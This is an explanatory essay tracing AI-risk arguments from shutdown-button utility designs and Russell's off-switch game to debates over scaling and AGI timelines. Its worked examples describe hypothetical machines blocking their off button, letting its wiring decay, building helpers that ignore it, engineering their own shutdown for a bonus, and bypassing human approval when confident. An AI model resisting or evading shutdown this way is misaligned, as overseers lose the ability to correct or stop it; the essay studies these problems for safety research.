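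The simplest attempt at a shutdown button gives the agent two utility functions. The normal one applies if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, a second one applies, which rewards only switching off safely. Suppose a factory machine would score 100 if it keeps working and 10 if it shuts down, and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody presses the button. Its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10, or 73. If it can block the button for a loss of 5 points, it scores 95, so it blocks the button. Raising the reward for shutting down to 120 reverses the problem. The machine's expected score is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 120, or 106, if it leaves the button alone, and 120 if it presses the button itself, so it presses the button.

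Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a remedy called utility indifference. The agent receives a bonus if somebody presses the button, and the bonus exactly makes up the difference between the two expected scores. Let *N* be what the agent expects to score if nobody presses, *S* what it expects from shutting down, and *p* the chance of a press. With the bonus *N* − *S*, the total is:

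$$(1-p)N + p\,[S + (N - S)] = N$$

With the bonus of 90, the factory machine's expected value is 100, however likely anyone is to press the button. Blocking the button would gain nothing and reduce that value by 5.

The trouble is that the agent now chooses its actions as though nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to attack the button, but it also has no reason to look after it:

| The machine's choice | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score without bonus | Expected score with bonus |
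|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 30% | 73 | 100 |
| Block the button | 95 | 0% | 95 | 95 |
| Save money by letting the button's wiring decay | 101 | 0% | 101 | 101 |

With the bonus, the machine lets the wiring decay, because that saves it one unit. For the same reason, it will build helpers that ignore the button if they require slightly fewer resources than helpers that obey it. The machine would not resist shutdown itself but may leave behind others that do.

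The bonus has another flaw if the machine calculates *N* from the cases in which nobody presses the button. Suppose the factory's result is 120 in a year of good weather and 80 in a year of bad weather, each equally likely, so *N* is 100. The machine could arrange for somebody to press the button in every bad year. Only good years would then remain among the cases without a press, so *N* would rise to 120, and the bonus would rise with it. The machine would expect 120 instead of 100, which gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown.

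Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions, and left the problem open. Their negative results can be derived without knowing how the agent works inside, so they would hold even for a machine built on an idea nobody has had yet, provided it had a utility function that its makers could write down and edit. In 2015 nobody knew whether the first AGI would have such a function.

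## The textbook authors' warnings, 1995–2019

### A question at the end of a textbook

MIRI worked outside the universities, but a milder form of its worry had already appeared in the field's standard textbook. Russell and Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995 and called its last section "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that they pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. He writes that researchers had always aimed to build human-level or superhuman machines but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded.

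Russell and Norvig went much further in the third edition (2009). Section 26.3 lists six risks of developing AI. Five of them, including unemployment and misuse, get a paragraph or two each, while the sixth, that success might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* quotes the section at length and reports that 1,200 universities used the book, so many students could encounter the ideas of Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky in their course reading.

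Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, and gave three ways in which it could go wrong:

- It may estimate the state of the world wrongly. A missile defence system might detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- It may have the wrong utility function. Suppose its makers tell it to minimise human suffering, added up over time. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so any future with people in it contains some suffering and an empty one contains none. The best plan by this measure is to end the human race as soon as possible.
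- Its learning may turn it into a system that behaves in ways its makers never intended.

They considered the danger from learning the most serious and the only one unique to AI, and introduced it with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. They explained that a fixed utility function would not solve it, because a very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revises its own values might notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill people because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

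The textbook presents this as Yudkowsky's problem and calls it one of mechanism design, meaning the design of rules and checks and balances under which AI systems can evolve safely. A commenter on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post that reproduces the passage, was fairly sure that Yudkowsky did not see the challenge as one of mechanism design. The two examples are valid whether or not Russell and Norvig read him correctly.

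None of this relied on large neural networks. Deep learning trains networks with many layers, and Russell dates its dramatic advances from about 2011, after the third edition came out. The textbook's first chapter describes AGI research as a search for a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment, which suggests that the algorithm had yet to be discovered.

Norvig shares responsibility for these pages, but the essays and the book that followed were Russell's own and are evidence only of his view. By 2013 Russell was convinced that the issue was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London, he named five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including an asteroid impact, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He picked superintelligent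 AI because it could help people avoid the disasters and achieve the rest. In April 2014 he repeated the claim in a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

### Better decisions for the wrong objective

Russell set out his reasons later in 2014 in a short essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, written for an online debate about whether the danger from AI was a myth. He conceded that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially those based on "blunt applications of Moore's law" or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He thought the sceptics were answering those arguments and ignoring the better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

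His own argument starts from the ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions whose results have high expected value under a utility function that people have presumably specified. That function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. A sufficiently capable system will also protect itself and acquire resources, as Omohundro had argued.

Russell then added that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a town has 100 units of water to divide between a factory and a river, and asks a machine to maximise the factory's output, which rises by one for each unit of water. The objective isn't hostile to the river but leaves it out, so the best plan gives the factory all 100 units.

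Suppose that the town in fact cares about both uses, and that its real satisfaction is the square root of the factory's water plus the square root of the river's:

| Water for the factory | Water for the river | Machine's score | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

A clumsy machine that reaches only 75 units does little harm, and the town may not notice that the objective is flawed, but a perfect machine does the most harm. Russell wrote in a companion essay for Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

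Including the river in the objective would not necessarily save it. If a unit in the river counts for a tenth as much as a unit in the factory, moving each unit to the factory still adds 0.9 to the total, so none is left for the river. The makers also have to get the weights and the rate of diminishing returns right.

The argument depends on the two uses competing. If the river had its own supply, the machine would have no reason to touch it. Russell wrote only that extreme values "often" result. But a system that can act on a large scale uses land, energy and money, and most things people care about need some of these too.

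Russell's argument does not address how anyone might build such a machine. He said that none of this proved AI would end the world, and that a convincing case for a more than infinitesimal chance was enough. Meeting that low bar justifies research into the problem, which he wanted, but does not establish how large the danger is. He called regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected, and proposed instead that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values.

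### Faster computers and missing ideas

In *Human Compatible*, Russell returned to the charts that extend Moore's law to predict when computers will overtake the brains of insects, mice and humans. He called them meaningless, because a faster machine running a poor algorithm "just means you get the wrong answer more quickly". He added that more data gives more opportunities for wrong answers.

Russell's figures suggested that the hardware for human-level AI already existed, but nobody knew how to program it. The Ferranti Mark I, the first commercial electronic programmable computer, executed about a thousand instructions a second. Summit, the fastest machine in early 2019, executed about 10¹⁸, a thousand trillion times as many. Russell put the human brain's theoretical maximum at about 10¹⁷ operations a second, though he did not think such comparisons especially meaningful.

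His remark about wrong answers is true of a program that performs a fixed calculation, but less true of one that searches or learns. A Go program that looks further ahead usually finds better moves, and Kaplan and colleagues found a year later that larger networks trained with more computing power predict text better. Extra computing power changes the answers these systems give as well as how quickly they give them. Believers and doubters disagree about whether it changes the answers enough to reach AGI, and comparing raw speeds cannot settle that.

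Russell suggested that a large enough quantum computer might use brute force to get past some of the barriers that stop today's "unintelligent" algorithms, without any conceptual advance. This fits awkwardly with his claim, a page later, that researchers could not make a machine really intelligent even if it were the size of the universe.

He also said that faster hardware helps research because experiments take less time. In a later interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he said that research also influences hardware. Companies built special chips for neural networks because researchers had already found networks that could recognise images and would do so better if they ran faster.

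Russell wrote in the book that if the world's leading experts pooled their best ideas and had unlimited resources, the system they built would fail. He named four conceptual breakthroughs they would need.

**Language and common sense.** A machine that could read would quickly acquire most of what people know, but reading requires knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to solve this problem with NELL, a program that collected over 120 million beliefs from the web between 2010 and 2018. It assigned high confidence to only 3 per cent of them, and people had to remove nonsensical ones, such as that Nepal is also known as the United States. Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would solve the problem, and thought that some hand-coded knowledge would help.

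**Cumulative learning of concepts and theories.** In 2015 physicists were able to detect gravitational waves from the merger of two black holes because they knew what shape of signal to look for. That knowledge rested on centuries of earlier concepts such as mass, acceleration and the electron. Russell described the ideal of the "big data, big network" approach as a large network that takes in all the sensory data people have ever had and produces the theory directly, and he said that "it cannot be done".

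Russell considered getting machines to discover useful high-level actions for themselves the most important step towards human-level AI, and thought that somebody might achieve it at any moment by combining existing ideas. Writing a doctoral thesis takes about a trillion muscle movements, too many to plan one at a time, so people plan with larger units, such as "buy a plane ticket", that their culture has already worked out. Engineers can train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but Russell wanted a robot that would discover for itself that standing up is useful.

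DeepMind's AlphaGo performed millions or billions of identical small calculations for each move. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, probably performed a few thousand, but of many kinds, including dividing the board into regions and ruling out whole classes of moves. Nobody knew how to make a machine manage such varied mental activity. Russell did not believe AlphaGo's method could work in the real world, where decisions involve billions of steps.

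In the passage about big data and big networks, Russell plainly rejected the scaling hypothesis before most people had heard of it. His item on language is now the most outdated. Large language models easily handle his example, a school science question about the best surface for a roller-skate race, and their makers achieved this mainly by training networks to predict text.

Russell would not give a date for superintelligence, but at a meeting in 2015 he said it would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Within two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that "sociopathic" robots could overrun humanity within a generation. Russell later put his children's lifetime at about eighty years and called his estimate considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

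Russell told Aventine that AI had already had perhaps a dozen or twenty conceptual breakthroughs, and that perhaps five or ten remained. If the first 12 to 20 took the 63 years from the field's start in 1956 to 2019, one came every three to five years or so, and another five to ten would take about 16 to 53 years. This assumes that breakthroughs keep coming at the same rate, which Russell did not claim. But by this reasoning, someone who rejects scaling and thinks several ideas are missing could still expect AGI within a working lifetime.

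Like Bostrom, he thought that superintelligence could arrive abruptly if only one idea were missing. But he thought that several were missing, so he was fairly confident that there was some time left before it arrived.

### The off-switch game

Russell called the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He thought this approach was a mistake from the start, because people cannot completely specify what they want. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport does not need to add that the driver should avoid running anyone over, because the driver already knows. A machine whose only objective was to reach the airport would have no reason to avoid pedestrians.

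Russell used social media as his example from existing technology. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. In the book he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but he told Aventine that the algorithms were one explanation among many for recent changes in society. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because an algorithm's incentive to change people's views does not show how much it changed them.

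As an alternative, Russell proposed a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, worked out how such a machine would treat its own off switch.

The machine is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a person. It does not know *U*, but it can assign probabilities to different values. It has three options:

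- It can act at once, bypassing the person. The expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* weighted by those probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person knows whether the action is good for them. They let the machine go ahead if *U* is positive and switch it off if *U* is negative, so the result is *U* or 0, whichever is greater. The expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)].

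Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks that the action could be either good or bad. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −8:

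| The machine's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The gain from waiting is 3.2 units, which is the 40 per cent chance of a bad result multiplied by the 8 units that would be lost. The machine would give up as much as 3.2 units to keep its off switch working, whereas the factory machine with Armstrong's bonus let the wiring decay to save a single unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the difference by the information the machine gets when someone presses the switch. A person's decision to press it is evidence that the action was bad. The machine would have no reason to let lightning cut its power at random, because that would provide no evidence about the action.

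The result depends on the person judging correctly. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 8 \times e \;=\; 6 - 9.2e$$

Acting at once is still worth 2.8, so the machine stops deferring when *e* is above about 35 per cent. The threshold is this high only because the machine is so uncertain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98*e*, so an error rate of 1 per cent is enough to make it go ahead without asking.

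Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a somewhat different model, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. They thought it partly desirable, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligent machine might judge every adult similarly unfit to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary machine beliefs and patterns of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that a machine has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and knows the person to be irrational.

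Russell dealt with part of this in the book. He argued that a machine that learns from people will become more certain over time and eventually stop deferring to them. This is harmless if the machine has learned the right preferences, since nobody would then want to stop it. But suppose it starts by assuming that a woman values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she values it at 12. It can never learn the true value. It will end up certain that the value is 25 and, like the old machines, will pursue a fixed objective, in this case a wrong one.

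His remedy was a machine that would not rule out any possible preference in advance, including preferences about things its designers had not thought of. One of his examples was the colour of the sky, which people rarely mention when they say what they want from climate policy. As far as he knew, nobody had a working machine of this kind.

He was nevertheless confident that the link between uncertainty and deference would survive when researchers made the model more realistic. Later work that he co-wrote shows that it survives only in part. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example a machine has some code for deleting files and can see whether it suits an old or a new operating system. The person knows which system is running but cannot see the code. All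 four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person says no to code for the old system, where the average result is −1, and yes to code for the new one, where it is +2, so the expected value is 1. The expected value rises to 1.75 if the machine asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old one without asking, because the worst result there is a loss of 1. The person is perfectly rational and the machine has exactly the same goal, yet in the best joint plan the machine sometimes bypasses the off switch.

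The machine would again defer fully if it could tell the person everything it has seen, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make it defer less. This matters because the machines people most want to be able to switch off are likely to know much more than their users.

The off-switch game's results do not depend on scaling, because the game assumes nothing about how the machine learns or how large it is. It does assume that engineers can give a machine the objective of satisfying human preferences, along with suitable uncertainty about them, which is hard to do in a trained neural network.

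### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell often answers people who think superintelligence is centuries away by telling a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons that split others. In Russell's account, the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

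The story shows that something can be close even when the leading expert says it is far off. It also resembles AI in one respect, which Russell pointed out to Aventine. Physicists had known since 1905 that atoms contain enormous energy, and doubted only that anyone could release it. People likewise know from the human brain that general intelligence is physically possible.

Russell's example of an expert whose confident denial proved wrong does not show that a breakthrough in AI is near. He chose it because the expert was wrong, and a fair test would also count the confident denials that turned out to be right. AI experts have more often been too optimistic about progress. In 1956 the organisers of the conference that founded the field hoped that one summer's work would bring a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem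 of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

"Essentially solved" also overstates Szilard's progress. He still needed a suitable element, and he did not demonstrate neutron-induced fission in uranium until March 1939, five and a half years after his walk. An attentive observer would have had some warning during those years. Szilard also needed only one idea, whereas Russell thinks AI needs several. The analogy supports preparing before there are signs of success, because the decisive idea may come without any, but it doesn't help in judging whether success is ten years or a century away.

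### The disputes of 2014 to 2016

Many AI researchers rejected the warnings in these years, and Russell collected their objections. One was that superintelligence could not exist. In 2016 a panel of researchers published the AI100 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which stated that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon or probably even possible. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, took this as the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He replied that the panel gave no argument, and compared it to a group of leading cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure.

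He was right about the missing argument, but he read a good deal into the sentence, which is about a race of robots like those in films and includes the word "probably". He also suggested that the panel was uniting to defend the field against a perceived attack. That is a guess about motives and does not bear on whether superintelligence is possible.

The writer Kevin Kelly objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. A machine could likewise gain control of people without beating them at everything.

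Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, accepted that superintelligence might come one day but compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also rejected Ng's comparison because the world is already spending heavily on more capable AI, which he thought was more like moving everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

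Russell's asteroid analogy shows that distance alone is no reason to wait, but it is less effective against someone who thinks early work would be wasted. An asteroid's path is predictable, and engineers know roughly what they would have to deflect. A scaling doubter expects AGI to come from an idea nobody has had, and may reasonably wonder how to make such a machine safe in advance. Russell's best answer is work like the off-switch game, which makes assumptions about a machine's objective but none about its method.

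The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agreed that it might well understand, but replied that it would have no reason to avoid the trouble if doing so was not part of its objective. Yudkowsky had struggled with the same gap between understanding and acting. Russell's reply applies to any machine with a fixed objective that leaves something out. Brooks could still argue that nobody would build a capable machine with such an objective, but Russell wanted to make sure of it.

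Others thought AI would be dangerous only if it had particular motives. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, said machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered with Omohundro's argument that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious risk. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people who point out how things could fail, which is what he was doing.

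The dispute with Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was about what experts believed. In 2016 he asked a group of AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and published the result under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Russell was one of those who had answered "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines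 a bad outcome with an existential catastrophe, so it does not show that half of them feared extinction. Dafoe and Russell found the two surveys consistent on timing, and added that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

They also noted that Bostrom had never claimed AI was close to a breakthrough, and that he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but stood by his article as a source of unique data. He wrote that time would tell on the many details where they still differed.

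## How the success of large models changed the arguments, 2016–2022

### Planning for an AI without new ideas

MIRI designed its mathematical work for a machine that nobody could yet describe, but in November 2016 Paul Christiano proposed that safety researchers should plan for one they could already describe. He later ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models (Filan 2021).

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour, built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Engineers would take a known learning method, give it enough computing power and adjust the details until it worked. He claimed only that the chance of this was above 10 per cent. His reason was that, over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding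 of thought.

Christiano guessed that an hour of safety work would be worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as it would if AGI arrived later. If there is a 10 per cent chance of prosaic AGI, which would come early, and a 90 per cent chance of some other kind, which would come late, then an hour spent preparing for the early kind is worth 0.10 × 10 = 1, and an hour spent preparing for the late kind is worth 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. So someone who thinks the scaling hypothesis is probably false can still have reason to prepare for it being true. Christiano also expected much of the work to carry over to other kinds of AGI, since they would probably use many of the same techniques.

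His account of the danger did not depend on an intelligence explosion. He expected engineers to train a superhuman prosaic system by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to collect more of a measured reward. For example, such a system might run a company for profit. While the system is weak, the shareholders and the law can control it. If it becomes much more capable than either, nobody has a ready way to make it act for the shareholders, because their interests are harder to measure than profit. Its owners could restrict it, but a rival that didn't restrict its own system would gain an advantage.

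Christiano reported that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought it was probably infeasible to align a prosaic AGI. On their view, people would need to understand intelligence far better to build a safe one, and would be in deep trouble if they built any AGI before that. This claim about safety is compatible with thinking that present methods might reach AGI. MIRI took machine learning seriously, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight areas of research on keeping learning systems aligned as they become more intelligent. But MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* still held that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be "too opaque to align in practice".

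Christiano replied that nobody should be confident the problem is unsolvable, because such confidence would require ruling out every possible solution. If it were unsolvable, people would need to know early so that they could agree not to build such systems. Neither side thought the success of existing methods would be reassuring. In MIRI's view, it would mean AGI was arriving by the route hardest to make safe.

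### What Yudkowsky concluded from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. It used one neural network both to suggest moves and to judge positions, while its predecessor had used a separate network for each. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. At each move the program used the network to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves without looking ahead, so the next round of play started with a stronger network.

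In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the program's success as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, who had expected progress to depend on knowledge that many people accumulate and share. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory had built it.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he had been wrong, writing that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He had lost money betting against AlphaGo. His argument for a sudden takeoff had mostly been about machines that improve themselves, but Go programs had overtaken the best players within about two years without any self-improvement, because engineers had made the design simpler and better.

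Hanson answered that one capable system built around a simple tool is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system must be. He thought the best evidence was the complexity of existing systems with broad abilities, such as the human brain. Go is also unusually well suited to fast learning, because its rules are exact and a program can play itself as often as its owners can afford and learn the true result of each game. Yudkowsky agreed that these features helped but pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn the same game. If Hanson now thought the real world contained facts a machine could not learn quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down so others could check it.

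The result does not clearly favour insight over scale. DeepMind's better design was a new idea of a sort, but it worked by turning large amounts of computing power into skill.

A few months later, in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris that MIRI published as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, Yudkowsky said that current methods for getting AIs to do anything "do not seem to me to scale to general intelligence". In context, he was talking about controlling what a system does, though the remark could be read as a rejection of scaling. He went on to say that "our current methods of alignment do not scale". He also allowed that the first AGI might come from whoever had the best theory or "possibly just the most vast quantities of brute force".

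Yudkowsky's reason was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimised people only for leaving copies of their genes, but people do not have that as an explicit goal. They have hundreds of smaller goals, such as enjoying food and company, that used to help them pass on their genes. He expected the same of any method resembling gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score. If engineers train a network so hard on a task that it becomes generally intelligent, its goal need not be to do that task.

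Christiano thought the analogy to evolution was good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how hard it is. No one was trying to prevent the mismatch during evolution, whereas engineers can train a system on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different behavior, and they can use a slightly weaker AI to help check a stronger one. He thought breeding animals for docility was a closer comparison, and that people had a reasonable chance of breeding docile superhumans with the basic techniques they already have. But breeders have always been cleverer than their animals, and Christiano's answer to that difficulty relies on each new system being only a little more capable than the one that checks it.

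### GPT-3 and the Stanford report

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which it had trained by imitation learning to predict text that people had written. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had quite expected this. Christiano had thought that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely come from reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky had expected in 1999 that an AGI would learn while it was thinking, with no separate training phase.

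GPT-3 partly fits Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, since a simple design gave it broad abilities without a separate component for each. But the method soon spread to other companies, and the model got its knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned without records of human games. Both the spread of the method and the reliance on human writing fit Hanson's side.

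*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by a large group at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report stressed that scale brings new capabilities that nobody planned, and that developers increasingly build on the same few models. If fifty products use the same foundation model, a flaw in it affects all fifty instead of just one. The report acknowledged that researchers did not clearly understand how these models work, when they fail or what they can do.

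"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) discussed catastrophic risk in its chapter on safety and alignment. It said that existing foundation models might be far from posing such risks, and that dangers from much more advanced systems were more speculative than present harms such as misuse, though far greater in magnitude. It gave no probability. It contributed to the argument by discussing large-scale catastrophe, in a mainstream academic survey, as a possible result of developing existing methods further. Russell and Norvig had raised the same danger twelve years earlier but could not name a method that might lead to it.

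### Yudkowsky's reply to a forecast based on scaling

By late 2021, the most detailed forecast of AGI relied on scaling. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had estimated the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to a human brain. She then projected when somebody could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* summarises her result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

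In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky rejected the method. He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted almost exactly when supercomputers would reach his estimate of the human brain's computing power, but he was wrong to expect strong AI at about the same time, around 2010.

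The essay's best evidence comes from the history of machine learning. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. Training one much larger model, as a modern engineer would, was not a useful alternative, because wider networks helped little and deep ones did not work. Cotra's report assumed that every two or three years, better algorithms halve the computation a task needs. Yudkowsky calculated that, on this assumption, the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any 2021 result with about 50 times the computing power. He thought this plainly false, because no amount of computing power would have made the older techniques work that well.

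Yudkowsky conceded that adding more layers had already removed "a pretty large bite" of the knowledge people would otherwise need. He accepted that somebody might build a world-ending AI by gradient descent, and guessed that, if so, it would happen before about 2040. Elsewhere he acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

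But he was certain that more efficient methods than the present ones existed, and he expected researchers to look for them. He mostly suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to what Cotra counted as human size, would soon stop improving and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better" (GPT-4 did not yet exist).

At the end of 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that scaling GPT would lead to AGI, yet he expected AGI sooner than a forecaster whose model assumed that something like that scaling would work. He wrote that his behaviour implied a median date well before 2050, and he had given Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. His doubt about scaling made his expected date earlier because he thought a better method would come first.

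Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. The report used present methods to put a rough limit on how long AGI might take, since a better method could only make it arrive sooner. It did not predict that engineers would build AGI that way. Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this in the dialogue, where the character who stands for Open Philanthropy objects that a forecast cannot be both worthless and predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He holds that the method reveals little about timing, and that his own view happens to give earlier dates.

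In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that each side had been partly right. He had taken Yudkowsky to be predicting a change of method, but none had occurred, and the scaling laws had mostly held. But Cotra's dates now looked about twenty years too late. She had expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent she had assumed.

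Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3's design has not been tested exactly. Current models far surpass GPT-4, but companies have also added reinforcement learning and let models work for longer on each question. These additions are arguably the new ideas he expected. But he also predicted that the loss itself would level off early, and the record of the scaling laws counts against that.

### Premises that need no particular route

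Some of the older arguments apply to a large neural network as well as to the machines that Good and Bostrom imagined.

Large models have not weakened the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's goals are separate from its ability. Engineers can adapt a single trained model to be polite or abusive, or to write secure or insecure programs, without making it noticeably less able. If the thesis were false, the danger would fall sharply, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would correct its own bad goals.

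Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2020 that people often inferred too much from the thesis. A goal and an ability may be separable in principle, but engineers usually develop them together. Someone building a house-cleaning robot, for example, can't make it good at housework first and choose its goals later, because learning to clean well includes learning not to throw away the owner's papers. A robot with badly wrong goals would clean badly, and nobody would sell it. Yudkowsky's evolution analogy is a reply to this argument. Natural selection shaped human goals and abilities together, but the goals still diverged from reproductive success once people invented contraception. Garfinkel's argument is strongest when a machine works in conditions similar to those it was trained in.

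Instrumental convergence also still holds, but as before, only for systems that plan towards lasting goals. A model that only predicts the next word shows little sign of such planning. Companies have since trained models to carry out long tasks, and these models are closer to the kind of agent that Omohundro described. People who expect useful AI workers therefore can't discount this premise as easily as people who think AGI will remain a predictor of text. If the premise is false, a misaligned machine would be less likely to resist correction and therefore less dangerous.

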